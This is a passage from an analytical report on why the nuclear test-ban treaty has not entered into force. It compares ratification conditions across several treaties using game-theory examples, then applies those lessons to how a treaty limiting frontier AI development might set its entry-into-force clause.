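The UN Security Council could prohibit testing without any treaty. Its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter can bind every member state, including those that never signed the test ban. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Three of the holdouts, the United States, China and Russia, are permanent members.

The Council has so far chosen a much milder measure. Resolution 2310, adopted in September 2016, was its first specifically about the test-ban treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), 42 states co-sponsored it, including Israel. The resolution called on the eight states whose required ratifications were still missing to ratify, and urged all states to support the Vienna organisation. It also took note of the five nuclear-weapon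 states' joint declaration of the same month.

Security Council Resolution 2310 (2016) did not invoke Chapter VII, and "calling on" states to ratify the treaty does not oblige them to. The United States and China both voted for the resolution and have still not ratified the treaty. Egypt, then a member of the Council, abstained. The resolution was more useful in supporting the existing monitoring system, because it encouraged host countries to send their stations' data to Vienna before the treaty enters into force. Although the text was mild, Republicans in Washington still objected to the Obama administration's attempt to give the treaty legal effect without the Senate.

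A binding resolution would go further, but Carlson doubts that the five permanent members would support one. It would also seem to confirm India's fear in 1996 that the treaty would lead to Chapter VII measures against states outside it. The permanent members would be imposing a ban on others while being able to veto its enforcement against themselves. A binding resolution also might not work, since North Korea has tested five times in defiance of one.

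The Arms Control Association (2025) has proposed more modest interim steps. It wants the five nuclear-weapon states to hold technical talks about very small explosions at their test sites, and the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to endorse the testing moratorium more strongly. These steps would not require any ratifications, but they would not bring the test-ban treaty into force.

### The options compared

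In the table, "among participants" means that inspectors could enter only the states that had accepted the arrangement.

| Option | Holdouts' consent needed? | New ratifications needed? | Inspections possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article XIV conferences | Yes, all nine must still ratify | Yes, by the nine | Only after entry into force |
| Amendment under Article VII | Yes, all nine must ratify first | Yes, by the nine | Yes, but only because the treaty would already be in force |
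| Provisional application of the whole treaty | No | Not internationally, though some parliaments may insist on a vote | Yes, among participants |
| Provisional application of Article I alone | No | Usually not | No |
| Collective waiver | No, but all 179 ratifying states must agree | No | Yes, among participants |
| Koplow's Implementing Agreement | No | Consent to a second treaty, perhaps by a shortened procedure | Yes, among participants |
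| New treaty requiring any 65 ratifications | No | Yes, by every state that joins | Yes, among participants |
| Amending the 1963 treaty | Yes, the United States and Russia | Yes, by a majority of its parties, including the United States, Britain and Russia | Only if the amendment provides for them |
| Binding Security Council resolution | Yes, in that the United States, China and Russia must not veto it | No | Only if the resolution orders them |
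| Another resolution like 2310 | Yes, in that the same three must not veto it | No | No |

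## How other treaties set the condition, and what game theory says about how high it should be

Most other arms control and environmental treaties have needed no such repairs, because their drafters chose conditions that the willing states could meet. The table compares eight of them with the test ban, measuring time from the date each treaty opened for signature and listing only the states that mattered most to its purpose.

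| Treaty and opening date | Condition | Time to entry into force | In at the start | Out at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 2 months | All three | France, China |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, February 1967 | Every state in Latin America, plus steps by outside powers, but each state may waive this for itself | 14 months, for the first states to waive | Mexico | Argentina, Brazil, Cuba |
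| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | The same three as in 1963, plus any 40 | 20 months | All three | France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Any 11 with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | 15 months | United States, Soviet Union, Japan | China, India |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | Any 65 | 4 years 3 months | United States, China, India | Russia, Iran, Pakistan |
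| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | n/a | n/a |
| Kyoto Protocol, March 1998 | Any 55, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years 11 months | Russia, Japan, European Union | United States, Australia |
| Paris Agreement, April 2016 | Any 55 with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 6 months | United States, China, India, European Union | Russia |
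| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, September 2017 | Any 50 | 3 years 4 months | No nuclear-armed state | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Naming states did not delay the 1963 treaty. The three governments on its list had just negotiated the text, and all three ratified it within ten weeks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named the same three, which were also its depositaries. The United States and the Soviet Union deposited their instruments of ratification on the same day, 5 March 1970, so neither had to accept the treaty before the other. France and China did not join until 1992, so the treaty might have entered into force 22 years later if the clause had named all five nuclear powers of the day.

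A treaty can take effect even if every negotiating state must ratify it. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give the example of the 1992 convention protecting the north-east Atlantic, which required ratification by all 13 governments concerned. It took effect in 1998. Those governments were neighbours that had already cooperated under two older agreements, and none had said it would refuse to ratify.

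Australia modelled its proposal of individual waivers on Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco, which had the strictest condition in the table apart from the test ban's. Mexico waived the condition for itself in 1967. Brazil ratified in 1968 but was not bound by the treaty until it waived the condition in 1994. Cuba completed the membership in 2002. The nuclear-weapon-free zone worked for decades among the states that chose to be bound, but the absence of Argentina and Brazil was a real weakness because they had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes.

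The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is at the other extreme. It needed ratification by any 50 states, and it took effect without a single state that has nuclear weapons. Britain's ambassador feared this outcome for the test ban in 1994. Supporters of the prohibition treaty knew it would happen and went ahead because they wanted to stigmatise the weapons. A drafter who wants inspectors at a test site would need nuclear-armed states to join.

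The dates alone cannot show which clause is best, because the treaties required very different sacrifices. Two of the cases are more informative because the condition visibly changed what a powerful government did.

### The chemical weapons deadline

By mid-September 1996, 63 states had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. The Harvard Sussex Program's *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force* (1996), an editorial in a bulletin on chemical and biological weapons, called it certain that neither the United States nor Russia would be among the first 65. They were the only two signatories that had declared stockpiles of chemical weapons.

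The US Senate was due to vote on 12 September, and supporters seemed to have well over the two-thirds they needed. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, sent the Senate majority leader a letter setting conditions that the editorial called "deliberately impossible". Republican senators had to choose between the treaty and their candidate, so the White House asked for a postponement.

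Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, which set the treaty to take effect on 29 April 1997 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997*, 1996). After that, the US Senate could not stop the treaty. It could decide only whether the United States would be a member when the other members elected the executive council and hired the inspectors. Members also had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave the American chemical industry a reason to lobby for the treaty.

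*US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) reprints a letter that Senator Joseph Biden sent to every senator on 15 April. He warned that the convention would take effect in two weeks "with or without the United States". The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, calls the deadline "critical". He knew the campaign well, having chaired a coalition of groups that ran public education on the treaty, and he also gives plenty of credit to other factors. The election was over. Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, made the treaty a priority. The administration accepted 28 conditions and gave Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, a reorganisation of the foreign policy agencies that he had wanted for two years. Dole reversed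 himself and endorsed the treaty just before the vote.

Opponents objected to the deadline itself. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it "artificial" because the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. This was legally correct, but the deadline still mattered because joining late had disadvantages.

The Senate of April 1997 was, if anything, less friendly than that of September 1996, because several Republicans who favoured arms control had retired in between, so a change of senators cannot explain the result. The end of the election campaign explains part of it. The deadline probably explains why the administration finally put in the effort. Parachini reports that officials rescheduled the meeting to approve their plan for the ratification campaign four times before holding it in mid-December, four and a half months before the treaty was due to take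 effect.

Russia faced the same deadline and missed it. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that Moscow had postponed ratification at the last moment. The main obstacle was the estimated $3.3 billion cost of destroying the Russian stockpile, which a deadline could not remove. China joined in April 1997, a few days before the treaty took effect. Pakistan and Iran joined in the autumn, and Russia ratified in November. The Harvard Sussex editorial had predicted that the treaty would attract such states once it was in force.

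The low number was still a risk. If a few more senators had opposed the convention, it would have taken effect without either of the countries that admitted to having the weapons. The date also had no effect on governments that did not want to join, such as Egypt and North Korea.

Parachini warned in 1997 that the test ban had no comparable date. He expected its opponents to say they could not judge a treaty without knowing whether it would ever take effect.

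### Kyoto and the 55% rule

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. According to the United Nations treaty register, it could take effect only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including developed countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The second requirement is a share threshold, which is met when the ratifying states account for a set share of some total. Such a threshold can make a particular state's ratification indispensable without naming that state.

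At first, no single country could keep the Kyoto Protocol from reaching its 55% emissions threshold. The United States had the largest share, 36.1%, and the others could reach 63.9% without it. President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, and Australia announced in 2002 that it would stay out too. The table uses the emission shares that governments agreed on at Kyoto.

| Developed countries ratifying | Share of 1990 emissions | Enough? |
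|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| All except the United States, Australia and Germany | 54.4% | No |
| All except the United States, Australia and Japan | 53.3% | No |
| All except the United States, Australia and Russia | 44.4% | No |

After the United States withdrew, the protocol could lose only another 8.9 percentage points and still take effect. Russia had 17.4%, so it gained a veto, although the treaty's text gave it none. Once Australia refused as well, the margin fell to 6.8 points, and Japan (8.5%) and Germany (7.4%) each had a veto too. Both ratified in mid-2002, and Iceland had already become the 55th state to ratify that May, so the protocol's entry into force then depended on Russia alone for two and a half years. Russia's ratification, which UN News' *Russia hands Annan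 ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes as vital, raised the total from about 44% to almost 62%, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

Russia benefited from its position. At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim each year for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this would help Kyoto. The timing suggests a bargain, though Russia had other reasons to join the protocol. Its emissions were capped at their 1990 level but had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it had to do little to comply and had surplus allowances to sell.

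Unlike any of the test-ban holdouts, Russia was the only country still needed, so the others knew exactly what its ratification would buy.

A 65% threshold would have kept the protocol from taking effect after Bush withdrew, while a 40% threshold would have let it take effect without Russia. The drafters' choice of 55% let the treaty survive the loss of the largest emitter but not of a second large one, which was a reasonable margin for a treaty whose costs the big emitters would bear. They chose the baseline less well, because it covered only developed countries in 1990 and so gave no weight to China, which became the world's largest emitter soon after the protocol took effect. Annex 2 has the same fault, since it lists states by the reactors they had in 1995 and 1996.

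The Paris Agreement counted recent emissions from the whole world. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the other countries' 62% would have been enough to bring it into force without them. Both joined at the same time in September 2016, and the European Union's ratification a month later met the condition. Letting each government set its own target did much to speed this up, because it made joining a small burden.

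### A game with ten states

A simple game helps show when a strict condition is useful. Ten states are considering a treaty. A state that complies loses 1, but its compliance gives each of the ten states, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. If all ten comply, each gets 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.0.

Without a treaty no state complies, because a state that complies loses 1 and gains only 0.3 from its own effort. Even if the other nine comply, a state does better by staying out, because it then gets 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 instead of 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.0. Every state has the same reason to free-ride.

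If the treaty instead takes effect only when all ten states have ratified, a state that refuses no longer gets 2.7, since the other nine will not be bound either. It gets nothing, so no state gains by refusing. Ratifying is also safe, because no state is bound until all ten have ratified. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents minimum participation rules in these terms, as a way of dealing with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

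A lower bar brings free-riding back:

| Condition | States complying | Each complying state gets | Each state outside gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any seven | 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14 |
| Any nine | 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| All ten | 10 | 2.0 | n/a | 20 |

Under the first two conditions, each state would like to be one of those left outside, so it may announce early that it won't join, to make the others join instead. In *Not It*, McEvoy tested this kind of contest in the laboratory and found that participants opted out faster when free-riding paid more.

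The strictest rule stops being the best if complying is much harder for one state than for the others. Suppose that complying lowers the payoff of one of the ten states by 4 instead of 1. If everyone complied, that state would get 3.0 − 4 = −1.0, so it refuses, and under the ten-state condition every state gets nothing. If the treaty required only the other nine, each of them would get 1.7. The reluctant state would get 2.7 for doing nothing, which would irritate the nine, but they would still be better off than with no treaty.

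The ten-state condition gives any state whose cost is below 3 a reason to join, because such a state prefers being in the treaty to having no treaty. A state whose cost is above 3 prefers no treaty, and the same condition lets it veto the treaty. Drafters may be unable to tell the two kinds of state apart during negotiations, because a state that only wants to free-ride will also say the treaty is too costly.

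The nine could also pay the reluctant state to join. It needs at least 1.0 to break even, or about 0.11 from each, which would leave each of the nine with about 1.89. That is more than the 1.7 each would get by going ahead without it, so requiring its ratification and offering compensation can make sense. But if it still refuses, they get nothing. On these numbers, they should take the risk only if they are at least 90% sure the offer will succeed, since 0.9 × 1.89 is about 1.7. The reluctant state will also notice that it can ask for far more than 1.0.

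The 90% figure comes from invented payoffs and doesn't apply outside the game, but the imbalance behind it is more general. If the last state joins, it improves a treaty that is already worth having, but if it stays out, the treaty's whole value is lost. With a waiver, the nine would lose only the years they spent waiting.

In the game, an outsider benefits from the others' restraint but does them no harm. In arms control, an outsider can also make the others less secure. Suppose each of the nine loses a further 2 in security by being bound while the tenth state remains free. A treaty among the nine would then be worth 1.7 − 2 = −0.3 to each, and they would be right to insist on all ten. Pakistan could plausibly claim such a loss from a test ban without India, but Britain could not.

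The result can also depend on whether the drafters require nine particular states or any nine of the ten. If they know which state will refuse, the two rules give the same result. If they are wrong about which one, the treaty can still take effect under a rule of any nine, but not under a list of names. Naming states works better when all ten are willing, because a rule of any nine would let one of them stay out.

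### Barrett on agreements that enforce themselves

Suppose the ten states had no entry-into-force condition and simply formed a group whose members comply only when doing so benefits them jointly. Each member that complies loses 1 unit and gives every member, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A group of three would therefore not comply (3 × 0.3 = 0.9), but a group of four would (4 × 0.3 = 1.2).

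A group of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop complying and the leaver would lose its 0.2. In a group of five, a member would do better to leave, since it would still benefit from the restraint of the other four and would get 1.2 instead of 0.5. Only four of the ten therefore comply, although all ten would be better off if everyone did.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett used a game of this kind to prove that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through an agreement that enforces itself. The limit depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. But cooperation among that many countries can last only when they gain little from it. In the ten-state game, for example, if each complying state gave each of the others 0.11 instead of 0.3, a group of all ten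 would hold together, because the remaining nine would find it pointless to continue if one left. But each would gain only 10 × 0.11 − 1 = 0.1.

An entry-into-force condition seems to avoid this result, since it brings in all ten states when the gains are large. There are two reasons to doubt that it fully does. The first is that the condition governs joining, not staying. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that countries can't be forced to join a treaty and can withdraw from one they have joined. Once the ten-state treaty is in force, a state that leaves gets 2.7 if the other nine carry on. The condition protects those nine only if the treaty also lapses when a member leaves, and the test-ban treaty has no such rule.

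The other is credibility. If one state refuses, the remaining nine lose 1.7 each by waiting for it, so they will be tempted to change the clause and bring the treaty into force without it. A state that expects this can refuse and then free-ride. A strict condition therefore deters free-riding best when it is hard to change. The drafters of Article XIV made their condition credible, probably without meaning to, by making amendment impossible before entry into force, but this also meant they could not relax it if a state refused.

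Starting with fewer states can work if the treaty itself penalizes staying out. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. India at first refused to join because it planned to expand production, but it joined in 1992. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on an interview with Barrett, India changed its mind because it could see its export market shrinking as more countries joined, and because members were offering money to help it switch to other chemicals.

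Negotiators could not have done this by naming India in the protocol's entry-into-force clause. The trade restrictions applied only once the protocol was in force, so India could have delayed them by refusing to ratify. Nuclear testing has no obvious equivalent, since test explosions are not traded. The closest is civil nuclear trade, which India wanted, but supplier countries have already allowed India that trade.

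### Why states agree to a minimum

Governments set the condition before they decide whether to join, and some expect to stay out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why such governments accept a minimum at all. In their model, states first agree unanimously on how many must join, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they choose their policies, such as how much to pollute. The model predicts that only some states will join, and that the minimum will be high enough that the treaty could not take effect without every one of them.

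A state outside a treaty gains from a high minimum number of ratifications, as long as the treaty can reach that minimum without it. In the ten-state game, a state that means to stay out gets a payoff of 2.7 if the treaty requires the other nine and only 1.2 if it requires four, so it has good reason to vote for nine. A state that does not yet know whether it will be inside or outside would prefer ten, because the average payoff is 2.0 under a ten-state rule and 1.8 under a nine-state rule.

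India's proposal of 65 ratifications partly fits this reasoning, since other states could reach that number without India. The model's unanimity rule resembles the consensus rule in Geneva, but the model does not account for a majority taking the text to another body and outvoting the objector.

### A laboratory test

McEvoy and colleagues tested whether people choose sensible conditions and then meet them. They divided 72 participants into groups of six, which stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the members first voted on how many of them had to join an agreement for it to take effect, and the number with the most votes became the rule. Each member then decided whether to join. Everyone could see how many others had joined or refused, so the last people to decide knew whether the agreement depended on them.

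In each round, a participant who stayed out of an agreement earned 10, plus any benefit from those who joined. Anyone who joined an agreement that took effect gave up the 10, but each person who joined earned everyone in the group of six 4.5 on average. The experiment had two main versions. In one, every contribution counted, so a group did best if all six joined, and each then earned 27. In the other, contributions after the third added nothing, so it was enough for three to join. Those three would earn 13.5 each, and the three who stayed out would earn 23.5 each.

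| | Best if all six join | Best if three join |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 120 | 120 |
| Groups chose the best number as the rule | 86 rounds (72%) | 59 rounds (49%) |
| Agreement took effect when they had chosen it | 82 of 86 (95%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Agreement of any size took effect | 102 rounds (85%) | 57 rounds (48%) |
| Share of the maximum possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When everyone's contribution was useful, groups that required all six almost always succeeded, while those that chose a lower number succeeded in only 20 of 34 rounds. The 87.5% is also higher than the results of three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no vote on a minimum, in which participants earned between 22% and 60.5% of the possible total.

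Groups did worse in the second version than self-interest would predict. An agreement of three left every member better off than no agreement (13.5 against 10). Yet it failed 31 times, 29 of them because someone whose participation was essential refused to join, and 18 of those people had voted for a minimum of three. In 31 other rounds, the groups required all six to join, although three of the contributions would be wasted.

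McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. Some people would rather earn 10 like everyone else than earn 13.5 while others earn 23.5 for doing nothing. That may well be right, but because the groups stayed the same from round to round, a refusal could also have been a tactic to make somebody else pay in the next round.

Governments can dislike inequality too, as China's wish for equal standing in 1996 shows. The experiment suggests that negotiators will tend to set the ratification threshold higher than the problem requires, because a high threshold feels fair.

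The experiment is much less reassuring about whether states can then meet the condition. Every participant stood to gain if all six joined, so nobody was in the position of the state whose cost is 4. The 95% success rate comes from groups whose members all wanted the agreement, could watch one another decide, and were finished in a minute. The experiment also had only twelve groups, six in each version. A group with one member who lost money by joining would have been a better model of the test ban, and a rule requiring all six to join would presumably have failed every time.

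### The odds for a list of 44

A long list also makes failure more likely even when no state is hostile, because every state on it must ratify. Suppose each of the 44 states in Annex 2 had a 95% chance of ratifying and decided independently of the others. The chance that all 44 would ratify is about 10% (0.95^44). For that chance to reach 90%, each state would need a 99.8% chance of ratifying.

Allowing a few absences makes a large difference on the same assumptions:

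| Ratifications required out of 44 | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 44 | 10% |
| 42 | 62% |
| 41 | 82% |
| 40 | 93% |

These figures show how quickly small doubts add up, but they are a poor forecast for the test ban because states do not decide independently. Pakistan considers what India does, and China probably considers what the United States does. When each state is 95% likely to ratify, the chance that all 44 do could be as high as 95% if they move together, or close to zero if one state's ratification makes another less willing. A drafter therefore learns rather little about the whole list from each state's odds without also knowing how the states influence one another.

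Absences also cluster when states' decisions to ratify are linked. If each state in Annex 2 had independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the drafters could have expected about two to be missing. Nine are missing, and the odds against that many or more would have been over a thousand to one.

Not all 44 states started at 95%. The chance that every state on a list ratifies can't be higher than the chance that the least willing one does. If 43 states had been certain to ratify and India had a 5% chance of ratifying, the treaty would have had a 5% chance of entering into force. For a drafter with little time, finding out about the least willing state is more useful than getting more reassurance about the other 43.

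## Should an AI treaty name the states it depends on

A treaty limiting the most advanced AI would depend above all on the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. Its drafters would face the choice that divided the test-ban negotiators in 1996. They could require both countries to ratify before the treaty binds anyone, or let it take effect without one of them. Campaigners and researchers have published complete drafts of such a treaty. The two discussed here cover chips, inspectors and sanctions in detail, but neither has a clause on entry into force.

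### What the existing texts contain

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require permission for runs above 10^22. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

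MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles of the agreement, and none sets a condition for entry into force. But other parts of the text depend on when the agreement takes effect. A model finished before then is exempt from the 10^24 FLOP limit, though any single run of further training on it may use at most 10^23 FLOP. Companies would therefore have a reason to rush to finish their largest models, much as France and China finished their last nuclear tests while the test ban was under negotiation.

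The Vienna Convention's default rule would therefore apply, and every negotiating state would have to consent. MIRI frames its draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later, so the rule would require only those two to consent. That may suit MIRI, but if twenty governments negotiated the same text, any one of them could hold it up.

The draft makes the two countries indispensable in other ways too. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and Council members pay the regular budget. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Without China, the Council would have one member and nobody could lawfully approve such a run. To let the agreement start without one of the two, the drafters would have to rewrite its institutions as well as loosen the entry-into-force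 clause.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same limits on training but a different council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of its fifteen seats, and elected states fill the other ten. Most decisions need only a majority, and ten members make a quorum, so the elected states could run the council even if all five permanent members stayed out. Parties would have 120 days from entry into force to declare their large clusters of AI chips and move them to monitored sites, but the draft has no article that determines when the treaty enters into force. Under the default rule, every government that negotiated the text could block it, which would work badly here because the drafters expect the international community as a whole to take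 part in the negotiations.

Both drafts are meant as illustrations, and negotiators often leave final clauses until the end. The test-ban negotiators did so and had eight days left when India refused.

The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second phase, international institutions would keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. A treaty creating those institutions would have to take effect early in the 20 years to be of much use, but the test-ban treaty has gone 30 years without taking effect.

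The first binding international treaty on AI does not name the states that must ratify it. The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius needs ratification by any five signatories, including at least three of the organisation's 46 member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month period after that condition is met.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry is from June 2026, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including all three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed. The United States signed in September 2024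 but has not ratified. China has not signed and took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if the parties agreed unanimously to invite it.

An easy condition for entry into force has therefore not brought the convention into force quickly, even though it asks much less of governments than a limit on AI development would. The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, it does not apply to national defence, and it exempts research and development unless testing could interfere with those values.

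### Which states a limit would need

MIRI's technical governance team describes an AI chip supply chain that runs through a handful of companies. The table combines the team's account with the countries' roles in developing AI.

| Place | Why a limit would need it |
|---|---|
| United States | Leading AI developers; companies that design most AI chips, chiefly NVIDIA; the memory maker Micron |
| China | The other leading AI developers; a chip industry that is trying to replace foreign suppliers |
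| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost all of the processors |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which with Micron dominate the market for the high-speed memory that AI chips use |

A limit would restrict American and Chinese companies, so those two governments have to accept it. The other three places matter mainly for enforcement, because they can refuse to supply countries that stay outside the treaty. They can do that without joining it themselves. The Dutch government, for example, already restricts sales of ASML's machines to China under its own export rules.

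A drafter who copied the method of Annex 2 and listed every state that makes advanced AI chips would have to leave out Taiwan, the most important producer. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and the UN Secretary-General, the usual depositary for large treaties, does not accept Taiwan's instruments of ratification. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear example. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

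Neither the United States nor China seemed close to accepting a limit on AI when these drafts appeared. Scher and colleagues thought that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world AI organisation in July, but its purpose was cooperation rather than a halt. The two countries had reached one narrow agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

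### Requiring both without naming them

A share threshold could make a country's ratification necessary without naming the country, as the Kyoto Protocol's did with Russia. If a country has a share *s* of the world's AI computing power, the others can reach at most 100% − *s*, so it can block any treaty with a higher threshold.

Good figures are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and companies have built much more since. The table compares its estimate with three invented distributions to show how much the answer depends on the data.

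| Shares: US / China / everyone else | US can block a threshold above | China can block a threshold above | Everyone else, acting together, can block a threshold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 15 / 10 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| 70 / 10 / 20 (invented) | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| 60 / 25 / 15 (invented) | 40% | 75% | 85% |
| 50 / 40 / 10 (invented) | 50% | 60% | 90% |

A 55% threshold like the one in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement would require the United States to ratify, but not China, in all four rows. In the first three, the United States would meet the threshold alone. The treaty could then bind the United States but not China, which is the outcome American senators would be most likely to object to.

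An error of a few percentage points in the estimated shares would change who had a veto. On Epoch AI's estimate, a threshold of 88% would require both countries and nobody else. If China's true share were 10% and everyone else's 20%, as in the second row, the same threshold would no longer require China, and the smaller countries could block the treaty by staying out together.

Governments would also have to agree on what to count. An American company may own chips in a third country and rent them to a Chinese customer, so the chips could count towards any of the three countries' shares. Governments may hide military clusters. *New AI safety treaty paper out* outlines one proposal, which would track chips through customs and financial data and require companies to report their sales. That could produce better figures, but governments would have to cooperate on it before they had a treaty.

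Counting chip production would be worse, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, which cannot ratify. The states that can ratify might not account for even half of total production.

A threshold has the advantage of singling nobody out, which mattered to India in 1996. This probably matters less for an AI treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not mind being named in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where being listed recognised their importance. If a treaty depends on two countries, naming them is simpler than finding a percentage that picks them out.

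### Why it may be right to name the two leaders

The United States and China each have reason to fear being bound alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A clause requiring both countries to ratify removes this risk at the start.

How bad it would be for a country to stop alone depends on what governments think they are competing for. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military and economic advantage, a limit on only one of the leaders could leave the limited country worse off than no limit. But MIRI believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, a country that stops alone gains about six months to persuade the other side and loses little of value. The strongest argument for naming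 both states therefore assumes that building superintelligence first would be an advantage, which the best-known advocates of a treaty reject. Drafters still have to take the argument seriously, because the governments that would ratify the treaty are likely to see AI at least partly as a prize.

Naming the United States and China would also do less harm than naming India did. In 1996 most governments would still have found a test ban worth having without India. A limit on frontier AI without the United States would leave most of the known computing power unrestricted, so an American refusal would defeat the treaty's purpose whatever the ratification clause required. The case of China is less clear, because a coalition of the United States and the main chip suppliers could slow Chinese development by withholding chips and chipmaking machinery, and might think it worth temporarily limiting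 its own development while it did so.

This reasoning does not apply to the suppliers. Suppose the United States and China each have a 70% chance of ratifying, three supplier states each have a 90% chance, and each state decides independently. If the treaty requires only the United States and China to ratify, it has a 49% chance of taking effect. If it requires all five states, the chance falls to 36%, even though export controls could secure much of what the suppliers' ratifications would add.

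MIRI's team reaches a similar division, though it starts from the more alarming premise that one superintelligence built anywhere could be catastrophic. It proposes that a core group of countries start early, offer newcomers access to the group's computing clusters and restrict trade with countries that stay out. That is sensible even if a single holdout could cause a catastrophe, because a treaty that needed every country's ratification would protect nobody until the last one ratified.

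### The cost of waiting

A treaty can stall even when only two states must ratify it. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for their numerical limits. The two states had negotiated the treaty themselves, yet it took effect only in December 1990, sixteen years after they signed it. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the cap in the meantime. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of their precedents, needed ratification by all five signatories and took effect after eighteen months.

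AI can advance considerably in eighteen months. Scher and colleagues report that better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. A fixed limit in FLOP therefore allows more capable systems the longer governments wait for ratifications. The table applies that rate to the waiting times of earlier treaties.

| Wait before the treaty takes effect | Treaty with the same wait | What a run of 10^24 FLOP could then match, in FLOP at the time of signing |
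|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Paris Agreement | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 20 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | Test-ban treaty's minimum | 9 × 10^24 |
| 4 years 3 months | Chemical Weapons Convention | 1.1 × 10^26 |

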